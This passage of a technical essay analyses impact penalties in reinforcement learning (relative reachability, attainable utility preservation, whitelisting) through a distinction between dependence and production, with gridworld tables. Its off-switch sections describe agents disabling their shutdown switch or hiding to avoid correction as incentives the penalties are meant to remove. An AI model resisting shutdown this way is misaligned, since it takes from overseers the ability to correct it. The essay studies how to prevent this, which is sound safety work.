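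An obvious repair is to refund the agent when it prevents the damage. Suppose the penalty can be negative, so that each action costs RV(s′ₜ) − RV(sₜ) without the absolute value. Opening the door costs 0.99. Closing it one step later earns back 1, which discounting reduces to 0.99, so the two cancel exactly. But an agent that caught any falling vase would earn the same kind of refund, even if it had nothing to do with the fall. The shortcut for the rollout value lets us add up the discounted costs of a whole episode, counting the first action's cost with weight γ:

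total = RV(s₀) − (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ V(sₜ)

Since RV(s₀) is fixed before the agent acts, the agent can lower the total only by keeping V high. The refund therefore turns the penalty into a reward for whole vases, which gives the agent an incentive to interfere. For example, if V measured whether the sushi was still on its plate, the agent would take the dish off the belt.

In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues recommend combining the inaction baseline with a task reward that continues while the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues object to relying on the reward this way and conclude that offsetting is still unsolved and needs a new baseline.

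Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the agent chooses a plan for the next τ steps and compares its result with that of τ noops. This is in effect a short inaction baseline that restarts with each plan. If the window is long enough to include both opening and closing the door, the agent has a reason to close it. But the agent may also put a rescued vase back within that window, and the comparison misses any harm after the window ends. Naiff and Goel accept some offsetting over short periods because reversing a recent change is usually less harmful than reversing an old one. That seems reasonable for the door, but the rescued vase still breaks if the agent puts it back after one step.

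Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal graph, a diagram of which features of the world directly influence which others. For a task with a definite goal state, the designer would protect the effects of reaching the goal and let the agent undo everything else. This gives the desired behaviour with both the rescued vase and the open door. However, it requires a causal graph of the environment, and they leave open how to extend it to tasks with no single goal state.

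## Relative reachability: counting what the agent can no longer reach

Besides a baseline, the designer has to choose a deviation measure, which scores how much the present state differs from the baseline. The plain vase measure works only if the designer already knows that the vase matters. Relative reachability (RR) averages, over every possible state of the world, how much harder that state is for the agent to reach from the present state than from the baseline, so the designer doesn't need to know in advance what matters.

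### From reachability to relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

R(x; y) = max E[γᵣᴺ]

Here N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, E is the average over chance events, and the maximum is over all policies the agent could follow. Reachability therefore describes the best the agent could do, whatever it does next. In the undiscounted version, with γᵣ = 1, the number of steps doesn't matter, and in a deterministic world R is 1 if the agent can get to y and 0 if it can't.

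The unreachability measure uses only one of these numbers, the reachability of the baseline itself. RR uses the reachability of every state s:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

|S| is the number of states, and the sum runs over all of them. A state that has become harder to reach adds its loss to the sum, and a state that has become easier to reach adds nothing.

Krakovna and colleagues give an example with two vases, which the agent can break one at a time but cannot mend. The table compares the current state, in which the agent has broken the first vase, with a baseline in which both are whole.

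| State s | R from the baseline | R from the present | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both whole | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the first broken | γᵣ | 1 | 0 |
| Only the second broken | γᵣ | 0 | γᵣ |
| Both broken | γᵣ² | γᵣ | 0 |

The deviation is (1 + γᵣ)/4, which is 0.4975 for γᵣ = 0.99 and 1/2 without discounting. If the agent breaks the second vase too, the undiscounted deviation rises to 3/4. Unreachability would be 1 in both cases, because the agent can't get back to two whole vases.

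RR is less sensitive to the amount of damage than this example suggests. Each broken vase halves the number of states the agent can still reach. The first adds 1/2 to the undiscounted deviation, the second 1/4 and the tenth less than a thousandth, so RR gives an agent that has already broken nine vases little reason to spare the next. The additions shrink because RR counts each combination of broken and intact vases as a separate state. In an AXRP podcast interview, Victoria Krakovna mentions that one could also measure the reachability of sets of states. With one set for each condition of each vase, every breakage would add the same amount.

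### The Box experiment

In the Box environment, the agent earns 50 for reaching its goal and loses 1 for every move, so it saves moves by pushing the box into a corner instead of to the side. The unreachability penalty does not discourage this, because the agent can't fully undo either push. Agents with that penalty scored 0, the same as an agent with no penalty.

Pushing the box into a corner makes every state with the box outside a corner unreachable, while pushing it to the side rules out far fewer states. Krakovna explains on AXRP that irreversibility comes in degrees, since a box against a wall may lose one direction of movement while a box in a corner loses them all. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiment, relative reachability brought the agent close to the top score of 1 with all three baselines.

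The experiment is good evidence that relative reachability distinguishes recoverable from irrecoverable changes. It doesn't show whether the penalty measures what depended on the agent or what the agent produced, because these are the same when only the agent moves anything.

### The five cases

To apply RR to the five cases, let the average cover two coarse states, "vase whole" and "vase broken", and assume nobody can mend a vase. Both states are reachable while the vase is whole, but only "vase broken" is reachable after it breaks. The undiscounted deviation is therefore 1/2 if the vase is broken now and whole in the baseline, and 0 otherwise. This is half the value of the losses-only version of the plain vase measure.

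The table uses k = 3, and γ = 0.99 for the rollouts. The inaction column shows the sum of the penalties after steps 1 to 5.

| Case | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline with rollouts | Does the agent produce the breakage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | 0 | 0 | No |
| Idle backup | 1.5 | 0.015 | Yes |
| Removed safeguard | 1 | 0.485 | No |
| Standing by | 0 | 0 | No |
| Delayed effect | 1 | 0.485 | Yes |

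The agent receives the same penalty for removing the net as for putting the vase on the belt. Its penalty for smashing a vase that the belt would have broken anyway depends on how soon that would have happened. Both results fit a penalty that measures what depended on the agent rather than what the agent produced.

This verdict depends partly on RR's baseline. The first version of the paper, in 2018, combined RR with the inaction baseline, so the penalty measured dependence on everything the agent had done. The 2019 version used the stepwise inaction baseline, which narrowed this to dependence on the agent's latest action. With the starting-state baseline, RR would penalize the agent for the bystander's clumsiness, so it would measure neither kind of causation. On AXRP, Krakovna effectively defines dependence when she says that any difference from the world where the agent does nothing "is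 considered to be caused by the agent".

### Why an ability cannot be produced

The deviation measure adds something of its own, because it changes what the penalty is about. The plain vase measure compares the condition of the vase in two worlds. RR compares what the agent can do in them. The papers on RR do not discuss production, but the formula and Hall's account together suggest an argument that no choice of baseline could make RR a measure of production:

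1. Production relates events.
2. The reachability of a state is a fact about what the agent could do, and such a fact is not an event.
3. So an action cannot produce a loss of reachability, although the loss can depend on the action.

The first premise comes from Hall, who takes production to hold between events that happen at a particular place and time. He warns that some descriptions are "too disjunctive or extrinsic" to pick out an event. But dependence can hold between facts of any kind, and Hall thinks we can only rarely restate those facts as the occurrence of an event.

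Reachability seems to have both features that Hall warns about. The claim that the agent can reach "vase whole" is disjunctive, because it is true if any policy would lead there, whether by gluing the vase, replacing it or taking it to a restorer. It is also extrinsic, because its truth depends on what else the world contains.

One could reply that every lost ability has a physical basis. The agent can no longer have a whole vase because there are shards on the floor, and the blow produced those shards. On this view, RR in effect measures the production of the shards.

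Suppose, however, that the agent could use a repair kit in the next room to make the vase as good as new. Without the kit, the undiscounted deviation just after the blow is 1/2 (if the vase would otherwise be whole). With the kit, it is 0, because the agent can still reach both states. Everything from the swing of the agent's arm to the landing of the shards is the same in both cases. By Hall's thesis of Intrinsicness, the blow must therefore produce the same things in both, so what it produced does not determine the size of the penalty.

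Discounting reduces the difference but doesn't remove it. If the repair takes ten steps and γᵣ = 0.99, the deviation is (1 − 0.99¹⁰)/2, or about 0.048, which is still less than a tenth of the penalty without the kit. Krakovna makes the same comparison on AXRP when host Daniel Filan asks about an agent that fixes the vase. The discounted version still penalizes the breakage because the repair takes time. Neither version accounts for the repair's other drawbacks. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that a state one step away counts as close even if that step carries a large negative reward.

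It would not help a defender to enlarge the physical ground to include the lack of a repair kit as well as the shards, because that lack is an absence, and on Hall's account nothing can produce an absence. His proof assumes that a world in which nothing happens stays that way. The empty set of events is then sufficient for any given absence, so no non-empty set can be *minimally* sufficient, and the absence has no producers. In any case, the blow did not affect whether there was a kit next door.

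Beckers and Vennekens would reject this second answer, because they count omissions as links in a chain of production. The comparison between the rooms with and without a kit doesn't rely on that answer. It relies only on the thesis that the process between two events and the laws of nature determine whether one produces the other.

Destroying the repair kit can raise the penalty even when the agent breaks no vase. Suppose somebody else broke the vase yesterday and the agent burns the kit. The agent can no longer reach "vase whole", so the deviation from the inaction baseline is 1/2, the same as for smashing a vase that nobody could mend. A production penalty for breakages would be 0. Burning the kit is like taking away the net, except that it removes a remedy instead of a safeguard.

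An agent can also lose the ability to restore an object before the object breaks. If an agent drops a vase from a high window, the vase stays whole for a few seconds, but the agent can no longer put it back on the sill once it lets go. If the states include the vase's position, RR penalizes the drop immediately, even with the stepwise baseline and no rollouts. The plain vase measure needs a rollout to detect this harm. RR needs one only when the agent could still reverse the process it started, such as after placing a vase on a slow belt.

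The repair kit also shows that RR does not measure whether the *breakage* depends on the agent. If the kit is next door and nothing else threatened the vase, the breakage depends on the blow just as much as before, yet the undiscounted penalty is 0. With either inaction baseline, RR measures how the agent's own set of options depends on the agent. In a room without belts or repair kits, those options shrink whenever the agent breaks something, so a high RR penalty would still be a good sign that the agent had produced some damage.

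### Losses and gains

Relative reachability also resembles a production penalty when the agent catches a falling vase. With the inaction baseline, the agent gains a reachable state and loses none, so the undiscounted penalty is 0. A production penalty for breakages would also be 0, since nothing broke.

The two penalties are 0 for different reasons. RR is 0 because the maximum in its formula discards gains. A designer who replaced the maximum with an absolute difference would penalize the catch without altering any causal fact. The penalties differ when the agent prevents something that would have given it more options. Suppose a courier is bringing a vase to the room and the agent sends the courier away for good. In the inaction baseline, the vase arrives and the agent can reach various states that include it. In the present, it can reach none of them, so RR penalizes the agent. A penalty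 for producing bad outcomes would still be 0, as it was for the catch, because the outcome is only the absence of a vase, and for Hall nothing produces an absence.

Counting only losses therefore rests on the value judgement that losing an option is bad and gaining one is harmless. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* counts only decreases in its own value estimates, explaining that the aim is to penalize only negative effects. Other parts of RR also call for value judgements. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state a weight, perhaps learned from human feedback, because people care much more about being able to reach some states than others. On AXRP, Krakovna says that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of what people value.

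### From lost states to future tasks

The 2018 paper proposed RR because the measure matched the authors' intuitions about impact and worked in grid worlds. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, by Krakovna and colleagues, derives nearly the same measure from the idea that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. If the agent breaks the vase while crossing the room, it can't put flowers in the vase tomorrow.

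Their method imagines that the current task will end and that an unknown task will follow, in which the agent has to reach some goal state. Every state is equally likely to be the goal. An agent n steps from the goal would earn γⁿ. To avoid rewarding interference, the method adds an imaginary reference agent, which has done nothing since the start and now heads for the same goal from n′ steps away. The real agent earns its reward only when both have arrived:

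V = γ^max(n, n′) = min(γⁿ, γⁿ′)

If the agent is three steps from the goal and the reference agent is five, the value is γ⁵, so the agent gains nothing from being closer. If the agent is five steps away and the reference agent is three, the value is again γ⁵, but an idle agent would have had γ³. RR would count the difference, γ³ − γ⁵, as the loss for that state. The agent cannot change γⁿ′, so raising V is the same as lowering RR, but only in deterministic worlds.

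Like RR with the inaction baseline, the method therefore measures how far the agent's options depend on everything it has done. Its rationale also supports the second premise of the argument about abilities. Breaking a vase matters here only because the agent might need the vase for a later task. Krakovna says on AXRP that side effects would not matter in a throwaway environment with no future tasks. If a designer gave every task involving the vase a probability of zero, smashing it would carry no penalty, although the agent would still have produced the breakage.

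Krakovna and colleagues tested the method in five grid worlds. In their version of Vase, a vase stands on the shortest path to the goal. In the two Soko-coin worlds, the agent has to collect coins placed among two or three boxes, and can save time by pushing the boxes where it can't retrieve them. The table gives the average number per episode of interferences in Sushi and of side effects in the other worlds.

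| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, 2 boxes | Soko-coin, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to the starting state | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks with a baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks with a baseline, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reward for being able to return to the start failed whenever the task required an irreversible step. Collecting a coin makes the coin disappear, so the agent lost that reward however it treated the boxes and had no reason to be careful with them. The neural network estimates how reachable a goal is instead of storing every answer. In the largest world, the agent using it caused about a third as many side effects as an agent with no auxiliary reward.

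Removing the baseline changed only the Sushi result, where the network agent then interfered 0.64 times per episode instead of 0.05. The side-effect counts stayed the same to two decimal places. This is expected, because nothing moves in the other four worlds unless the agent moves it, so only Sushi tests whether the method separates the agent's effects from everything else that happens.

### Relative reachability in recent work

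Several papers from 2025 and 2026 discuss RR as background but don't build on it. *Small agents should know what their tools do* cites RR as an early approach to side effects, but compares ways of training language models on negative examples. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes RR but builds on attainable utility preservation.

One likely reason is that RR takes a lot of computation. The exact formula requires the reachability between every pair of states, and a room with 20 objects, each either whole or broken, has about a million states and a trillion pairs. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* adds that impact measures require an agent to observe the state of the world, which it cannot fully do in an open-ended environment.

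The definition of a state is also a problem. If a state included the position of every air molecule, the agent could never return to an earlier state. Krakovna and colleagues offer a variant that gives partial credit of e^−δ for reaching a similar state, where δ is the distance between the two states. The credit is 1 for an exact match and about 0.37 for a state at distance 1. Someone still has to define the distance. Krakovna says on AXRP that she prefers a description of the world that is as coarse as possible while still capturing the differences people care about.

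Another objection is that the measure protects the agent's abilities rather than other people's. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that the future-tasks method preserves the agent's own options. Suppose a household robot locks the vase in a cupboard and keeps the only key. The robot can still reach every state it could reach before, so its undiscounted RR penalty is 0, but the owner can no longer put flowers in the vase without the robot's help. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) makes a similar point about an assistant that reduces a bystander's influence while the same states remain accessible through others.

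That paper favors measuring the bystander's *empowerment*, roughly how much a person's actions can affect what happens next. In the cupboard example, empowerment would reflect the owner's loss. But Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent's empowerment can stay the same when it destroys one option and creates another. RR would still count the lost option in full, because it compares reachability state by state, so a gain in one state never cancels a loss in another.

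## Attainable utility preservation: change in what the agent could achieve

Relative reachability has to account for every state of the world. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces the states with a short list of goals and penalizes the agent for changing how well it could pursue each of them. Turner and colleagues usually gave their agents 30 randomly generated goals and found that five could be enough.

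Turner and colleagues start from the fact that designers often get a reward function wrong and correct it later. The correction is useless if the agent has already broken the machine it was supposed to operate. Nobody knows the correct reward in advance, but an action that makes one goal harder to achieve tends to make others harder too. Paint spilled on a factory floor, for example, interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, possibly including the correct one. An agent that stays able to pursue an assortment of random goals has therefore probably stayed able to pursue the one its designers had in mind.

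*Towards a New Impact Measure*, the 2018 blog post that introduced the method, attributes the difficulties of earlier measures to thinking about "effects on the world" at all. The formula still compares two courses of events, so we can work out which facts change the result, though on that view it may be a mistake to look for causation in the penalty.

### The formula

Each auxiliary goal i is a reward function of its own. Q_i(s, a) is the discounted reward the agent would collect for goal i if it took action a in state s and then acted as well as possible for that goal. The penalty adds up the changes:

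PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, noop)|

Turner and colleagues divide this by a scaling term and subtract the result from the task reward R:

SCALE(s) = Σ Q_i(s, noop)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

The factor λ does the same job as β in the general formula.

Suppose an agent stands next to a vase that it can smash but not mend. It has three auxiliary goals, each of which gives a reward of 1 for every step that ends with its condition met. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

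| Goal | Q after smashing the vase | Q after a noop | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vase is whole | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| The vase is broken | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| The agent is at the window, two moves away | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0 |

After a noop, the agent could still smash the vase one step later, so it would lose only the first step's reward for the second goal. The penalty for smashing the vase is 11 and the scale is 27.1, a ratio of about 0.41. With λ = 0.67, the value Turner and colleagues used, the agent loses about 0.27 in reward.

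Krakovna and colleagues note that AUP generalizes relative reachability if each state has its own goal, which gives a reward of 1 for reaching that state, and the agent cannot reach the state again in the same episode. Unlike AUP, relative reachability counts only losses.

### A contrast between two actions

Both Q-values in each difference start from the same state, and only the next action differs. The subtraction therefore has the form of a test for dependence, comparing the action with a noop. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) describes the other baselines as different choices of the second term, Q_i(s, noop). Neither text says whether the penalty measures dependence or production, but a penalty of this form cannot measure production in Hall's sense. Hall's production relates events, and what an agent could achieve, like reachability, is not an event.

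The scaling term makes the penalty depend on more facts outside the causal process. Suppose somebody has locked the door on the way to the window. The agent can't pursue the third goal, so both Q-values for that goal are 0. The penalty for smashing the vase is still 11 before scaling, but the scale falls to 19 and the ratio rises from 0.41 to 0.58. The locked door has nothing to do with how the vase broke, and the breakage still depends on the blow. Dividing by the scale makes the penalty relative to everything the agent could have achieved, so a broken vase counts for more when the agent could have achieved little else.

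The scale even depends on how the designer writes the goals. If every goal gave an extra reward of 1 at every step, the best way to pursue each goal would stay the same, and so would the differences. But each Q-value would rise by 10, the scale would be 57.1, and the ratio would drop to 0.19. Turner and colleagues also suggest dividing by the penalty for some mild action instead, which avoids this problem. For that action, the 2018 post suggests sending a signal to a device that makes one paperclip.

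The scale affects how much task reward would offset the penalty, but not which of two actions in the same state has the larger penalty, because all actions in a state share the same scale.

### One step or a rollout

In the formula above, the noop lasts for only one step. After that, Q_i assumes that the agent pursues goal i as well as it can. The penalty therefore compares the agent's action with pausing for one step, not with never acting. If a belt is carrying the vase toward a drop, but the agent could still lift the vase off in time after pausing, the belt does not reduce the penalty for smashing the vase.

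Turner and colleagues also describe a version with rollouts, for agents that have a model of the environment. The agent simulates taking the action in one branch and a noop in the other, then doing nothing in both until a fixed horizon, which was step 9 in their experiments. The penalty compares the Q-values at that point.

The next table applies both versions to the five cases, with γ = 0.99, k = 3 and a single auxiliary goal of keeping the vase whole. It leaves out the scaling term and multiplies the Q-values by 1 − γ, so a vase that stays whole forever is worth 1. The two middle columns differ in whether the agent would still have time after its first action to save a vase on the belt.

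| Case | One step, vase can still be saved | One step, too late to save it | Rollout to step 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Idle backup | 1 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Removed safeguard | 0 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Standing by | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delayed effect | 0 | 0.97 | 1 |

While the vase can still be saved, the one-step version looks much like a production penalty. It penalizes the agent in full for smashing the doomed vase and not at all for taking away the net. But it also doesn't penalize the agent for putting a safe vase on the belt, because the agent could still take the vase off again. If the agent then does nothing until the vase breaks, it is never penalized, because each later noop is compared with itself.

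The resemblance disappears when the agent has no time for a rescue. The blow and the shards are the same, but the penalty for smashing the doomed vase drops from 1 to 0.03, and the penalty for removing the net rises to 0.97. The stepwise baseline gave the same values with the plain vase measure. The one-step version therefore measures how the agent's prospects depend on its latest action, including the prospect of any rescue it could still carry out, whether or not it would.

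Leaving omissions aside, the rollout column matches the dependence verdicts for the final breakage. The belt would have broken the doomed vase by step 9 anyway, so smashing it adds no penalty. This holds only if the horizon comes after the drop. If the belt took twenty steps to drop the vase, a vase left alone would still be on the belt at step 9 and the agent could still lift it off, so the penalties would be those in the first column.

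The 2018 post suggests using the larger of an immediate penalty and a long-term one, to catch effects that fade while the agent waits. If the vase can still be saved, the larger of the one-step and rollout values is 1 for smashing the doomed vase, removing the net, or putting the vase on the belt, and still 0 for the bystander case. This would be a mixed verdict, since it covers everything that counts under either kind of causation except the omission. If the vase is past saving, the penalty for smashing it is again 0.03, so the combined penalty gives the production verdict only when the agent could have prevented the breakage.

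### The off-switch as a removed safeguard

Turner and colleagues use an off-switch example to illustrate the weakness of the one-step version. The agent will be shut down unless it disables the switch within the first two steps. The only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the agent is running. With γ = 0.996, an agent that runs forever gets a total discounted reward of 1/(1 − γ) = 250.

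The switch is a safeguard, like the net under the vase. If the agent disables the switch, the agent's continued running depends on that action. But on Hall's analysis, disabling the switch does not produce the continued running, because the power supply and the agent itself would be enough to keep the agent running if nothing else were present. A production penalty for the continued running would therefore be 0. The penalty could apply to damage the agent does afterwards, but by then nobody could use the switch to stop the agent.

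According to Turner and colleagues, Q is 250 after the agent disables the switch at the first step and γ/(1 − γ) = 249 after a noop, so the one-step penalty is 1. Their definitions seem to give 0, because an agent that waits one step and disables the switch at the second is never shut down. Both values are far below the penalty of 250 that the agent would receive if disabling the switch were compared with being shut down.

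At the second step, a noop does lead to shutdown. The agent would then collect 1 for the current step and nothing more, so the penalty for disabling the switch would be 249. Under the one-step version, an agent that intends to disable its switch therefore has a reason to do so early.

With rollouts, the agent is running at the horizon in one branch and switched off in the other. The difference is 250, and waiting until the last moment no longer matters. A dependence penalty should give this result when a safeguard is removed.

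The penalty also depends on what other people are likely to do. If the probability that somebody will shut the agent down is p, the rollout penalty for disabling the switch is 250p. That is 25 if p is 10% and 0 if nobody would ever use the switch, even though the agent tampers with it in the same way. In an example from the 2018 post, an agent at first thinks shutdown is unlikely, then sees a human getting the switch ready. Its baseline changes with its expectations, and the penalty for disabling the switch becomes large. According to the same post, an agent that expects to stay on is also penalized for shutting itself off.

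### Why preventing something costs as much as causing it

AUP takes the absolute value of each difference, so the agent is penalized for gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues concede that penalizing gains looks strange, since nobody minds if an agent gets better at pursuing the correct goal. They defend it with the example of an agent that expects to be shut down and hides in the factory. Hiding leaves the agent better able to achieve almost every goal than being shut down would. If only losses counted, it could avoid correction without penalty.

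Because AUP also penalizes gains in what the agent could achieve, it is even further from measuring what the agent produced. When an agent prevents its own shutdown, the result is an absence. An absence can depend on what the agent did, but Hall holds that nothing can produce one. A designer who wants to penalize an agent for preventing its shutdown therefore needs either a penalty that measures dependence or a list of forbidden acts, such as tampering with the switch.

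The drawback is that the penalty is as large for rescues as for damage. If an agent catches a vase riding towards the drop, the vase is whole at step 9 instead of broken, and the rollout penalty is 1, the same as for a vase that the agent puts on the belt. Catching a vase and disabling an off-switch have the same causal structure, because in both cases the agent stops something that was about to happen. The formula doesn't account for whether people wanted it to happen.

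### What the gridworld experiments show

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds, each with one side effect to avoid:

- In Options, the agent can push a crate into a corner, where it stays.
- In Damage, it can bump into a human who is pacing back and forth.
- In Correction, it can disable an off-switch that would otherwise end the episode after two steps.
- In Offset, it earns its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, and can then put the vase back.
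- In Interference, it can block a pallet on its way to a human.

The agent received a reward of 1 for its task. The experimenters also recorded a penalty, hidden from the agent, of 2 for the side effect. Each of the 30 auxiliary goals assigned a random number between 0 and 1 to every state. The agent learned its Q-values by exploring at random for 4,000 episodes, then taking a random action 20% of the time for another 2,000.

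The model-free agent in the next table used the one-step penalty. The other AUP agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model and used rollouts. Each variant changed one feature of the full method. Relative reachability used the inaction baseline and counted only losses.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with rollouts | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
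| Model-free AUP | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The Options and Damage tests show that the penalty works, but not which kind of causation it measures, because only the agent can do the damage in them. Every penalty in the table passed both tests.

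An agent with no penalty passed both Offset and Interference, so these two worlds can only reveal bad incentives that a penalty creates. Interference is evidence against the starting-state baseline, but it does not show whether a penalty measures what depended on the agent or what the agent produced. If the agent leaves the pallet alone, the pallet's delivery neither depends on the agent nor is produced by it. Offset is evidence against the inaction baseline, but a penalty on breakages the agent produced would also pass it.

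Correction is the informative test because the agent can remove a safeguard, its off switch. A production penalty would give it no reason to leave the switch alone. A pass means little by itself, since reaching the goal requires disabling the switch and an agent that never moved would pass. The comparison between variants is better evidence. With the same λ and the same rollouts, the agent left the switch alone when the penalty counted both gains and losses, and disabled it when the penalty counted only losses. The starting-state variant also failed, apparently because its formula compares against the start, when the agent was already running, so staying on is not a change. To pass, an agent needed a penalty that used inaction as the baseline and counted preventing what would have happened under it. Both features belong to a measure of what depended on the agent.

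The scaling term helps explain the numbers. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can't pursue any auxiliary goal. The penalty then equals the scale, so the agent's net reward is 1 − λ. Turner and colleagues report that the model-free agent avoided disabling the switch only when λ was above 1, which makes the net reward for reaching the goal negative. With rollouts, disabling the switch adds a further penalty of roughly λ. At λ = 0.67, the total penalty would be about 1.34 against a reward of 1, so the agent stays where it is.

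Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains. In earlier experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, relative reachability left an off-switch alone once it counted gains, which gives this some support. If they are right, the two methods differ in Correction because attainable utility preservation uses the absolute value, not because it replaces states with goals.

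None of the five worlds includes a second cause that would do the damage if the agent didn't. A test for this would put a vase on the agent's shortest path, with a belt about to break it anyway. Based on the formula, an agent with nine-step rollouts should smash the vase if the belt would break it before step 9, while a one-step agent should go around the vase if the agent could still have saved it. Turner and colleagues found that rollout length made no difference as long as the rollout covered the relevant events, but in this test it would decide the result.

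### Later versions of AUP

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied AUP to large, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. With a single random auxiliary goal and modest extra computation, the agent completed its task and avoided many side effects. Turner's dissertation describes measuring these side effects with SafeLife, whose score also measures what depended on the agent.

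Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, keep the random goals and the one-step comparison with a noop, but count only losses. Their agent can smash water vats in a grid world, and in some layouts a person is trapped in a vat. In one such layout, an agent with only the penalty left the vat standing 99.7% of the time and rescued the person 0.3% of the time. Adding a reward for improving the same Q-values, as estimated from the trapped person's position, raised the rescue rate to 99.8%.

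With this addition, doing nothing still carries no penalty, but the agent gives up a reward by not helping, which works like a penalty for the omission. Both terms compare an action with a noop, so both are measures of what depends on the agent. The experiments don't separately test what the agent produces, because the trapped person never moves and nothing else threatens the vats.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) departs further from the original design. It extends AUP to an agent that can't fully observe the world, and compares the average of each auxiliary utility under the agent's beliefs before and after a step. In the single-step version, "inaction" is an imaginary action that leaves the world exactly as it was, so the penalty doesn't compare the result with what would have happened otherwise. If one of the utilities were the condition of a vase, the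 agent would be penalized when a bystander broke it during that step. Like the starting-state baseline, this penalty therefore measures neither dependence nor production in a world that changes by itself.

Nayebi handles the off-switch with a separate term, which penalizes any change in the probability that the switch works, even if nobody was going to use it. This term protects the condition of the switch itself. An agent that cuts the wire produces the damage, and the damage also depends on the agent, so the agent is a cause in both senses. AUP with rollouts instead protects the shutdown that the switch would have brought about, so only a dependence measure covers it.

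*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* objects that AUP, like the future-tasks method, protects the agent's options and not other people's. The 2018 post considers defining impact by what humanity could attain, but calls this too complicated and argues that using the agent's abilities leads to better behaviour anyway. The off-switch example partly supports this choice, since an agent that must not increase its own power has less reason to resist its owners. But using the agent's abilities does not help an owner whose vase the agent has locked in a cupboard. The classification stays the same whoever's abilities the formula uses, because the penalty would still compare an action with a noop.

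In May 2026, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* replaced the Q-values with arbitrary scores qᵢ from a group of overseers, giving the penalty Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|, where a₀ is a cautious default action. The penalty still compares two actions, but it would respond to what the agent produced if an overseer gave every smashed vase the same bad score, regardless of what the belt was about to do.

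## Could a penalty trace what the agent produced?

None of the penalties examined so far measures production in all five cases. There is an argument that no penalty could:

1. A penalty exists to guide an agent's choices.
2. A rational choice turns on how outcomes depend on the available actions.
3. So every penalty is really about dependence.

Hall supports the claim about rational choice with the example of a weak player, who should sit out even though only playing could help to produce a win. Hall argues that saying the player helps to produce the victory by staying on the sidelines confuses production with the kind of causation that allows omissions to be causes. Billy, a fighter pilot, can do nothing that would help to produce the bombing, but the bombing depends on what he does, and that dependence is what he should consider when he decides whether to fire.

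As Hall allows, the answer changes if the player values only a win they helped produce. Suppose such a win is worth 1 and the team has a 30% chance of winning if the player plays. Sitting out is then worth 0 and playing is worth 0.3, so playing is rational, though selfish. The player still compares what would follow from each option.

A designer can write production into a reward in the same way. Suppose a robot loses 10 points for every vase it helps to break and 1 point for walking around a vase. If a vase stands on a failing shelf, the robot does better to walk around the vase and let it break when the shelf fails. The robot decides by comparing its options, as the player does, but the penalty for helping to break the vase is 10 points whether or not the shelf is sound.

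The argument therefore rests on a confusion between what a penalty measures and how an agent uses it. An agent uses any penalty by considering how it depends on the agent's choice, but the penalty can measure anything the designer can compute. For example, a penalty with a starting-state baseline measures change since the start. We have to look at a penalty's formula to find out whether it measures production, and the most likely candidates are penalties that use the actual course of events.

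### Whitelisting

Alexander Turner's *Worrying about the Vase* described a penalty called whitelisting in June 2018, three months before the post that introduced AUP. The agent divides what it sees into objects and assigns each one probabilities of belonging to different classes, such as 50% chair, 30% phone and 20% computer. It receives a penalty in proportion to how much probability moves from one class to another. The penalty exempts kinds of change on a *whitelist*, which the agent learns from examples of acceptable behaviour.

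In a comment below the post, TurnTrout writes the penalty as a function of two successive states, Penalty(s, s′). The basic version therefore doesn't subtract what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, though the post mentions such a subtraction as an optional addition. With that addition, each kind of change would have a quota equal to the number of times it would have occurred without the agent, and the agent would be penalized only for changes beyond the quota.

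To apply both versions to the five cases, suppose the agent recognizes every object with certainty and the whitelist does not include a whole vase becoming a broken one. Moving a vase or a net incurs no penalty, because it remains a vase or a net. The quota covers the whole episode.

| Case | Whitelist alone | Whitelist with quota | Production penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | 1 | 0 | 0 |
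| Idle backup | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Removed safeguard | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Standing by | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Delayed effect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

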